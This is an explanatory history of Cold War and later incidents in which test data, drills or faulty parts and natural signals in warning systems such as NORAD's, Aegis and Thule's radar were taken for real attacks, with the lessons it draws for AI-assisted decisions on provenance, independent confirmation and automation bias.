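# Tests, Simulations and Faulty Inputs Mistaken for Real Events: Precedents in Automation and What They Imply for AI

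## What counts as mistaking a test or a fault for a real event

Organisations that depend on automated warnings have to test them. They feed simulated missile tracks into air-defence computers, send practice messages through emergency alert systems and rehearse their response to attacks. The equipment also breaks, or picks up a natural signal that resembles what it is designed to detect. Several times during the Cold War and since, a rehearsal or a fault has looked just like a real event to the people on duty, and they have acted on it.

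The concern about AI is that the same thing will happen in AI-assisted decisions, in which a person acts on an AI system's output or an AI system acts under a person's authority. An AI system might receive test data, or detect something that is not there, and a commander or another piece of software might then treat it as a real event. Whether past accidents with older automation are good evidence for this concern depends a great deal on which accidents count as the same kind of mistake.

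### Four kinds of mistake

A live channel is the path a system uses to deliver information for people or machines to act on. Test data are invented or recorded inputs that engineers and trainers use to exercise a system; no event in the world produced them.

- Test data in a live channel. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the working screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command.
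- A faulty input, which is a reading that comes from a broken part, a misread natural signal or out-of-date data and does not match the world. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, an episode that The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts.
- A live command sent during a drill. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a missile warning to phones across the state while the agency was running an exercise.
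- A real event that someone takes for a test. Some sailors at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 thought at first that the Japanese aircraft were part of an American drill.

Test data in a live channel and live commands sent during drills both cause test-as-real errors, in which people mistake a rehearsed event for a real one. The Pearl Harbor sailors, who took a real attack for a drill, made the opposite mistake, a real-as-test error. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) could easily make real-as-test errors too, because developers train and evaluate them in simulated environments built to resemble real ones.

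Faulty inputs do not come from a rehearsal, and they need a different remedy. Provenance, the record of where data came from and whether a test produced it, can identify test data at once, but it does not help with a broken sensor, whose readings do come from the live system. The useful check in that case is independent confirmation, which means comparing the warning with a second source that would not fail for the same reason.

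### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

A false alarm is a warning of an event that is not happening, and a miss is a failure to warn of one that is. Sensors usually produce something like a score rather than a clear yes or no, so somebody has to choose the detection threshold, which is the score at which the alarm sounds.

Suppose a radar system rates every aircraft from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to an attacker and sounds an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Real attackers score between 50 and 90, and harmless aircraft between 10 and 70. With the threshold at 71, the alarm never sounds for a harmless aircraft, but it misses every attacker that scores 70 or less. With the threshold at 50, it catches every attacker but also sounds for every harmless aircraft that scores 50 or more. If *s* is the score and *t* is the threshold, the miss rate is P(*s* < *t* | attack)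 and the false alarm rate is P(*s* ≥ *t* | no attack). Lowering *t* can't raise the miss rate or reduce the false alarm rate, and where the scores overlap it trades misses for false alarms. Reducing both rates requires a better sensor, one that gives attackers and harmless aircraft scores that overlap less.

The US Navy made this trade in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not fired back. Navy commanders then received revised rules of engagement that did not require them to wait until they were shot at. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled the change in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which examined how the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian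 airliner fourteen months after the Stark attack. Intelligence services set thresholds too, if less formally. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that collects declassified records. An officer under that instruction has much more reason to report a doubtful sign than to hold it back.

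How far to believe an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often the real event occurs, whether or not there is an alarm. If the event is rare enough, most alarms will be false even from a good detector. But the right base rate can be hard to find, and the Vincennes inquiry contains an example. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, so a crew judging from past challenges would expect the next one to concern a military aircraft. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in a single week that July, and the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping had taken place in February. It is not obvious which of these counts should have governed a crew's expectations about one unidentified aircraft climbing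 out of an airport that fighters and airliners shared.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Experimenters have studied it at length, and it is the main reason to fear that people would not challenge a false item in an AI system's output. People can also make the opposite error and disregard a machine that is right.

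### Four conditions for a precedent

A case must meet four conditions to count as a precedent here, because an accident can be alarming and still have little bearing on AI.

1. An automated system carried the false item as real. Otherwise the case is one of human misjudgement, which needs no machine.
2. A primary record documents it: an investigation, a log, sworn testimony, a declassified memorandum. Stories of near-disaster tend to improve in the retelling.
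3. Someone or something acted on it, if only by raising an alert or sending up aircraft. A false reading that everyone ignored shows that errors occur, but says nothing about whether people catch them in time.
4. The mechanism could recur in an AI-assisted decision. A fault peculiar to one obsolete circuit could not; an unmarked test message in a shared data feed could.

Records can show whether a case meets the conditions about the machine, the documents and the action. Whether it meets the condition about recurrence is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people will disagree. A case that meets only some of the conditions may still be instructive. Later sections apply the conditions to the main accidents, and two famous episodes from the 1980s show where the boundary of the definition lies.

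### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Jones (2013) published NATO's summary of the 1983 exercise in *The 1983 War Scare*. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November and involved no troops in the field. In the script, an opponent named Orange had already invaded and used chemical weapons. On the first day, NATO's commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons, and the exercise ended on 11 November with a second round of simulated strikes. It concluded a wider series of manoeuvres that did move troops, including 19,000 Americans who flew to Europe under radio silence.

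Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, described the Soviet military's reaction in a 1989 memorandum, which the State Department's historians reproduced in an *Editorial Note* in 2021. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November, with orders to arm a squadron in each regiment and hold it at thirty minutes' notice. The alert in another formation, the 4th Air Army, included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to a later intelligence report. Perroots saw only part of this at the time, and advised his commander that there was too little evidence to justify raising the American alert.

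Historians dispute how frightened anyone in Moscow was. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack. The Politburo's first meeting afterwards dealt only with domestic business. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand, and a member of the Soviet General Staff recalled that his colleagues listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles returned to the argument in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), after the Perroots memorandum came out.

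By contrast, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", according to its 1990 review, which drew on more than 75 interviews. The board thought that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger (National Security Archive, 2025). The State Department's historians judged in a note that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear on the basis of the available evidence". The department has since removed the note and the memorandum from its official history.

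The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The National Security Archive concedes that there is no evidence a Soviet launch was imminent. Both camps cite Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces, who remembered that his units went on combat alert and that their commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise. Both memories can be accurate if the alert was a precaution.

The dispute matters less here because on neither account did a machine confuse the exercise with an attack. Soviet observers knew that Able Archer was an exercise, but they may have feared that it was cover for a real strike. In a February 1983 directive, the KGB had warned its stations abroad that a strike would probably come "under the guise of maneuvers, training". Better provenance could not have calmed that fear, since a deceiver would also label an attack "exercise". The closest thing to a test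 message in the wrong place was a slip of the tongue. Jones found an American after-action report that raised concerns about staff who had called bomber sorties "strikes" over channels the Soviets might be monitoring. There is no evidence that anyone in Moscow acted on the slip.

The KGB was planning a computer system, under a project known by the Russian acronym RYaN, to weigh hundreds of signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Miles shows from East German files that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. Able Archer might have been a very good precedent if the system had been running. Because it wasn't, the case fails the condition that an automated system carried the false item, whatever one concludes about the alarm.

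### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Several of the crew believed that the ship's Aegis system, the most advanced air-defence system in the American fleet, was tracking an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

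Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Crowe at first told the public much the same, saying Aegis had tracked a descending aircraft at 7,500 feet. If so, the accident would have been a case of faulty input. But after investigators read the ship's data tapes, the Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had recorded a steady climb, to 12,370 feet at a range of twelve nautical miles and about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the launcher. During the climb, a petty officer had been calling out a falling altitude, yelling by the end, although the display in front of him showed it rising. Navy medical officers who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit.

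His certainty had begun with a radio signal in Mode II, a code that military aircraft use to answer identification queries and that the airliner never transmitted. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment accepted replies only from a limited range of distances, which stayed fixed over the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions, and the operator announced an F-14.

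The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports instead. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. This is the reverse of automation bias, and the investigators thought that a captain who had relied on Aegis alone might not have fired. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, given the unanswered warnings and the few minutes available, but General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought they may have been pivotal. Three others in the room supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently, in which case their agreement did not confirm the report.

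Better confirmation was available from the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose commander, David Carlson, watched the same aircraft climb on his own radar and concluded that it was an airliner. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had.

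Cox also complicates the verdict that human error, rather than faulty data, was to blame. Vincennes first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The computer then merged that track with one from the Sides and adopted the Sides's number, 4131, while 4474 was reassigned to an American jet descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not the airliner. The 1988 inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but the reuse of 4474 is a different fault. Cox's version also explains more easily than stress does why two crew members remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots when Aegis had recorded about 380.

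So the sensor readings were sound, and Aegis did not show the climbing airliner as diving. On altitude, then, the Vincennes case fails the same condition as Able Archer. The confusion over track numbers is harder to dismiss. If Cox is right, the computer gave a correct reading for a track number that the captain still thought was the airliner's. The same kind of mistake could happen in any AI system that merges reports from several sensors.

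## Simulated attacks that entered live missile warning systems

Test data entered the live channels of the American missile warning system at least three times between November 1979 and March 1980, and aircraft took off in response to the incident on 9 November 1979. How far a false warning could spread, and how soon anyone could recognize it as false, depended on which command posts received data from which sensors.

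### The warning chain and its conferences

The warning chain began with satellites that watched for the infrared glow of a rocket motor and ground radars that then tracked the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the system, called this pairing a critical part of the design because the two sensors detect different physical effects and each can be used to check the other.

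A warning left little time for checking. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through its flight (Borning, 1987). A missile from a submarine might take only 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Epic Incidents of History*, a conference talk on the 1979 alarm (Travaglini, 2023).

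Sensor data went to NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where a computer system called 427M processed them. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reports that 427M consisted of 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. One segment, which the auditors thought was the most critical part of the system, handled all messages from the sensors and to other command posts. It had two computers, one for live data and one as a backup.

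NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS, a new radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts, while the other radars sent theirs only to NORAD. A duty officer in Nebraska therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD.

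When the data were ambiguous or threatening, the four posts held a conference call at one of three levels. Hart and Goldwater's counts cover January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Deciding whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
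| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and taking first steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Dealing with a threat that persisted | None |

Duty officers were thus weighing a possible threat about twice a week. GAO counted a fifth threat assessment conference, in June 1980, which the senators' list leaves out. Neither count shows how often computers, as opposed to sensors, produced a false message. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that such computer errors might happen two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980. A week after the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.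 The National Security Archive has published his note.

### 9 November 1979

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum later that month. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the memorandum to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

The alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Brown's memorandum describes most of the events that followed.

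- **First alarm.** A test attack scenario appeared on NORAD's missile warning display, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was spurious, and they began the procedures for a mass attack.
- **Within a minute.** Officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Staff at NORAD began to notice inconsistencies at about the one-minute mark.
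- **The next few minutes.** The Pentagon's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes.
- **Under six minutes.** The conference judged the threat spurious. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, the level that would have brought in the president.

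The anomalies were easy to find because the simulated attack had entered the chain at NORAD's computers, after the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars were also working and detected none of the 200 missiles. Officers at SAC and in the Pentagon could see this on their direct feeds. Travaglini adds that the time of day in the test data did not match the actual time.

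Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says there was "no mistaking the signatures" of an all-out attack. That fairly describes NORAD's display, but not the warning system as a whole, because the sensors behind the display showed nothing.

Aircraft still took off, despite doubts about the warning within the first minute. According to Travaglini, commanders told crews only to prepare for take-off, but some took off anyway because of patchy communications. Brown told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures for launching both the fighters and the command aircraft. So independent confirmation came in time to stop a nuclear alert but not the precautions, which crews had to begin before anyone could be sure.

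Sources differ on how long the alarm lasted. Brown counts under six minutes from the first alarm to the conference's verdict. The Air Force Historical Foundation says that the test data flowed for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident there was no attack. The National Security Archive's 2020 collection of documents on the false alarms also gives eight minutes. These figures could all be right if NORAD made a formal statement a couple of minutes after the conference's verdict. But Travaglini says NORAD's commander reached his decision after about six minutes.

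Accounts also differ on the size of the imaginary attack. The 2020 collection gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, but Brown's figure of 200 covers only those launched from submarines, so the two need not conflict.

The accounts disagree more seriously about nuclear forces. Brown wrote that commanders activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no higher alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. PBS reports that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account if the crews took no further action. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing a top-secret memorandum that SAC's records could have contradicted. Bomber crews certainly did start their engines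 during the June 1980 alarms, which were caused by a faulty computer part, and later writers may have mistakenly attributed that detail to the November 1979 alarm.

Even in Brown's cautious account, the 9 November incident meets the conditions on the machine, the documents and the action for counting as a precedent. Whether the same mechanism could recur depends on how the test data entered the live warning system.

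### How the simulation reached the display

Newspapers reported at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live system, and many retellings still say so. In 2012, the National Security Archive called this account a distortion. It said engineers were using the simulated attack to test the 427M computers, and that the simulation then moved "inexplicably" into the regular warning display.

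Even an official military account gets parts of the story wrong. In *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, Smith, an Air Force public affairs writer, says that testers ran a simulation on the operational system instead of the backup, which may be roughly what happened. But Brown's memorandum contradicts Smith's claim that command centres notified the president.

NORAD never established the cause. A review board spent four months on tests and analysis, ending with a test on 14 February 1980. The suspected equipment was the Message Generator Recorder, a device for feeding test messages into the system. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the recorder's "precise mode of failure". His letter, which the National Security Archive has published, leaves open whether the cause was human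 error, computer error or both.

Travaglini offers a step-by-step reconstruction:

1. Officers were preparing for a test later that day. They tried to feed in a tape whose data carried a test tag, as they had done regularly since 1978. The two communications computers were running in a mode in which both used the same data. The recorder failed to connect to them properly.
2. The officers tried another tape, the "NJ scenario", which had no test tag. They had used it before to show that untagged data would override tagged data.
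3. The equipment behaved ambiguously, and the officers believed that the recorder was still disconnected.
4. A circuit that carried satellite data through Buckley, an Air Force base, cut out briefly, and the recorder became connected through a backup path. It transmitted the scenario, although there is no evidence that anyone told it to.
5. The last signal from Buckley had been number 001. The NJ scenario began with 002, so the computers could accept it as the next signal in the series.

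This account comes from slides for a talk, written more than forty years afterwards, and describes a failure that NORAD could not reproduce, but it fits the other evidence. If it is right, the popular story is correct about the tape but wrong about the mistake, because the officers loaded the tape deliberately, for a test, and did not realise that the recorder could reach the live system.

The missing tag mattered because NORAD's software treated any data not marked as a test as real. The officers knew what an untagged tape could do, since they had used this one to demonstrate it. A modern system could have the same default, so the case probably meets the condition about recurrence as well.

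NORAD was also testing software on the same computers it relied on for warning. According to Travaglini, NORAD asked in 1974 for a separate component for developing its own software, but budget constraints ruled that out, so it did the work in a partitioned section of the 427M network. GAO found that 427M was running five years late. It was not due to reach what the Air Force called initial operational capability until November 1981, two years after the false attack.

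### Did anyone wake Brzezinski?

The most famous story about the episode may come from another night or may never have happened. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later directed the CIA, wrote in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows* that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In Gates's account, Odom then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

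Gates said Brzezinski told him about the 3 a.m. call, and in 2012 the National Security Archive accepted it as part of the November alarm. But that alarm began at nearly nine in the morning. A New York Times article excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reported that officials had considered the warning too doubtful to justify notifying top government or military officials. The Archive suggested that officials had hidden the call from reporters, which is possible but would not explain the difference in time. UPI (2019) avoids this discrepancy by moving the whole alarm to 3 a.m.

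Other accounts give other dates. According to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, Brzezinski told Politico in 2013 that the call came on 19 November 1979. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates it to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), which shares much of its wording, gives 3 June 1980.

The June date fits the time of night much better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. It also fits the figure of 2,200, because the faulty part created false missile counts by replacing zeros with twos, and 2,200 contains only those digits (though Gates's 250 does not). But in the documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020, Odom says of the June conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." If he wrote that to Brzezinski, to whom he addressed most of his memoranda, it is an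 odd thing to tell someone he had woken three times with news of an all-out attack.

Part of the memory may come from an earlier alarm. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* about joining a conference call at 4 a.m. on 3 October. A radar on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Procedure called for a more urgent conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The duty officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still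 undetermined.

The October incident did involve a night-time call, a countdown and a frightened official, but the official was Odom, and Brzezinski read about it afterwards. Brzezinski dealt with false warnings of a mass attack five weeks later and again the next June, and he could easily have combined the three incidents when he told the story years afterwards. This is conjecture, and it is also possible that Odom rang Brzezinski in June and nobody wrote it down. The records do not support a call at 3 a.m. on 9 November, so the story of a president one minute from being asked to retaliate is not evidence about the effects of the test data that day.

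On 14 November, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message objecting that, according to reports, nobody had told either the president or the secretary of defense about the alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign.

### Two repeats in March 1980

Brown had assured Carter that "the possibility of recurrence of such an incident has been eliminated" because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning to everyone concerned. Within four months, test data twice entered the system as real by routes that did not involve that computer.

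The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) covers both cases. It consists of two memoranda dated 7 March 1980, one by the military staff and the other by William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

On 5 March, engineers were checking a new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast that had not yet entered service. They had run two simulations without trouble, but during another, at about 19:44 Greenwich time, the radar's computer wrongly identified one simulated target as real and sent the result to NORAD. A minute later NORAD convened a missile display conference. The staff did not regard the report as valid, because the site was not operational, and a NORAD general was present for the test. Unlike in November, the computer was already processing the data as a simulation and misclassified a single object within it, so a test label on the tape might not have helped.

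On 6 March, NORAD was running a much larger test with SAC, the Pentagon and a satellite ground station in Australia. At about 19:00 Greenwich time, a switch at the station was in the wrong position and test data went out as real. NORAD held a missile display conference four minutes later, and no military force reacted. According to the staff's memorandum, the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly, but according to Perry's, an operator at Buckley made the mistake and the station received an incorrect order.

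The data on 6 March, like those of November, were false but arrived as real. This time, however, the organisers had notified every participant 72 hours in advance. Lights in the NORAD command centre showed that a test was under way, and a voice line connected all the users throughout. When an attack appeared, the people looking at it already had a likely explanation and could ask the test team about it immediately. They could therefore tell where the data had come from, even though the data no longer showed it. In November, nothing in front of the staff had pointed to a test, and they had to work out from the sensors that the attack was false.

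However, advance notice can make it easier to mistake a real attack for a test. The test on 6 March was due to last six hours, and people who received a genuine warning in that time would have had good reason to dismiss it. The open voice line reduced this risk because the test team could have said that a launch was not part of the test.

The March cases are weaker precedents than the November alarm because the response never went beyond an internal conference. They are still useful evidence of how test data enter live systems. A rule against one connection did not address a correlation error in a radar computer or a switch on another continent.

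### Moorestown, October 1962

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a case from the Cuban missile crisis in which neither advance notice nor a second sensor was available. On the morning of 28 October 1962, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, part of an improvised network for watching Cuba, reported to NORAD that a missile from the island was about to land near Tampa, Florida. NORAD had almost no time to check the report, and the doubt ended only when the predicted impact time passed and nuclear detonation sensors registered nothing.

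The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The satellite seemed to confirm the simulated attack at a time when everyone was expecting a real one. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating. Moorestown would normally have known that the satellite was coming, but the centre that issued those predictions had been given other work for the crisis.

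## Faulty parts and natural signals read as missile launches

In 1962, the radar at Moorestown correctly detected a passing satellite, but a test tape made it look like a missile. Warning systems have also raised false alarms with no test tape running. Sometimes a broken part produces false data, and a screen shows missiles although no sensor has detected anything. At other times, a sensor correctly detects something real, such as the moon or a research rocket, and the computer or the crew misidentifies it as an attack.

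Faulty parts and natural signals both produce faulty inputs, but they call for different checks. Comparing the screen with the raw sensor readings quickly exposes false data from a faulty part. It can't expose a false alarm caused by the moon, because the moon's echo is in the raw readings too. Catching that error takes a different kind of sensor, or somebody who knows what else is in the sky.

### June 1980: a failed chip and a badly designed message

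NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts so that they could tell the line was working. Hart and Goldwater explain that this message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer put the message together. In late May 1980 one of its circuits began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each command post. A message that should have reported 000 missiles could arrive as 002 or 200.

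NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers because their data arrived by another route, as Brown told Carter in a memorandum of 7 June (US Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). NORAD also had no display of what it was sending out, so the people with the most sensor data could not see the warning that everyone else was asking about.

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
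| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | Nothing | 9,000 missiles, briefly |
| 3 June | 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200; later 2,020 land-based missiles | 200 submarine-launched missiles; later 220 land-based missiles | Nothing |
| 6 June | 2,000 land-based missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

Nobody raised an alert on 28 May, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The alarm on 3 June lasted about half an hour. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear weapons, reconstructed it for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), his project's website, from official records that do not always agree. In Washington time, the main events were these:

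- **2:25 a.m.** SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200.
- **2:27.** SAC's duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. The screen then cleared, and SAC had the crews shut the engines down but stay on board.
- **2:31.** SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:37.** The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Its duty officer convened a missile display conference two minutes later, after which the screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.
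- **2:49.** The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The president's command aircraft near Washington had taxied into position earlier but stayed on the ground.
- **2:57.** The conference ended. SAC ended its own alert a minute later.

Officers at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons:

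1. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
2. The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
3. The command posts were seeing very different attacks.

The first reason was by far the strongest, because a bad chip in the multiplexer could not affect the sensors. The other two depended on luck. If the chip had sent every post the same steadily rising count, only the sensors would have shown that the alarm was false.

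The bomber crews started their engines because SAC's procedure required it whether or not anyone believed the warning. SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, where a missile from a submarine could destroy them within minutes. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* on 13 June that the force therefore had to raise its readiness on any indication of missiles, "however unlikely". He stressed that starting engines was a routine precaution and easy to reverse.

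The threat assessment conference is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer convened it to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous", since NORAD had judged the data false about nine minutes earlier. The conference also set off new precautions. According to the National Security Archive, the Pacific command aircraft took off after officers had established that the warning was false, and it stayed up for several hours.

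Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the cause was still unknown. NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error if it came back, and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration in the hope of reproducing the fault. The false missiles reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not catch them immediately. SAC sent its crews to start engines again, although everyone now knew that the system could display missiles that did not exist, and the command posts had opened a permanent telephone line to one another for such situations. The conference call ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC continued its alert for another 13 minutes, and false numbers kept appearing for most of that time.

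The higher-level response on 6 June was more restrained than on 3 June. GAO counted an extra threat assessment conference on 6 June, probably by mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from that day, reports that the alarm stayed below the level of such a conference and that the president's command aircraft did not move.

Hart and Goldwater say the attempt to reproduce the first alarm caused the second, and GAO says the second happened during "operational testing". Podvig leaves open whether it was a coincidence, which is fair, because an intermittent fault might have returned anyway. NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive), confirms that the computers were back in their 3 June arrangement. Engineers were therefore looking for a fault on equipment that was still sending live warnings to the bomber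 force. The mistake resembles the one NORAD had made the previous November, when it tested software on its working computers, although no test data were involved in June.

The evidence that the chip caused the June alarms is good but incomplete. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins, and one of them, by the contractor Ford Aerospace, concluded that the chip was at fault. Yet Brown reported in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence, as the National Security Archive notes. Stray 2s also do not explain the 6 missiles on the Pentagon's screen or the 9,000 at Fort Ritchie, as Podvig points out.

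The failed chip, which cost 46 cents, became the most famous part of the story. The Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design", which mattered at least as much. Some parts are bound to fail in a system of that size. This failure sent crews running to their bombers because a single wrong digit could turn a routine line check into a missile warning, and nothing checked the outgoing message against the data that went into it. If the line check had used its own format, as it did after June, the same chip failure would have garbled the check and perhaps led to a call to a technician. Podvig observes that the constant message was a clever way of making sure the circuits worked, and that it added a new way for the system to fail.

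Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because the officers gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though their sensor data showed no attack. The two views are easier to reconcile if the officers' judgement, which was quick and sound, is distinguished from the first precautions, which a rule required regardless of that judgement.

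Podvig also asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment. That worry is reasonable, but the officers in 1980 needed sensor readings that had not passed through the same computer, not an explanation of how the false numbers had arisen. Such readings would be even more valuable with an AI system.

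The senators also worried about whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown shared this concern, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

The June alarms meet all four conditions for a precedent. A machine carried the false item, official records describe it in detail, aircraft crews acted on it, and any modern system could have a routine status message that looks almost the same as an alarm.

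### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar was picking up echoes from the moon rising over Norway, and none of its parts had failed.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. A pulse takes about a thirtieth of a second to travel to an object 5,000 kilometres away and back, but about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches each echo to a recent pulse, it will place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, at a distance where a missile might be.

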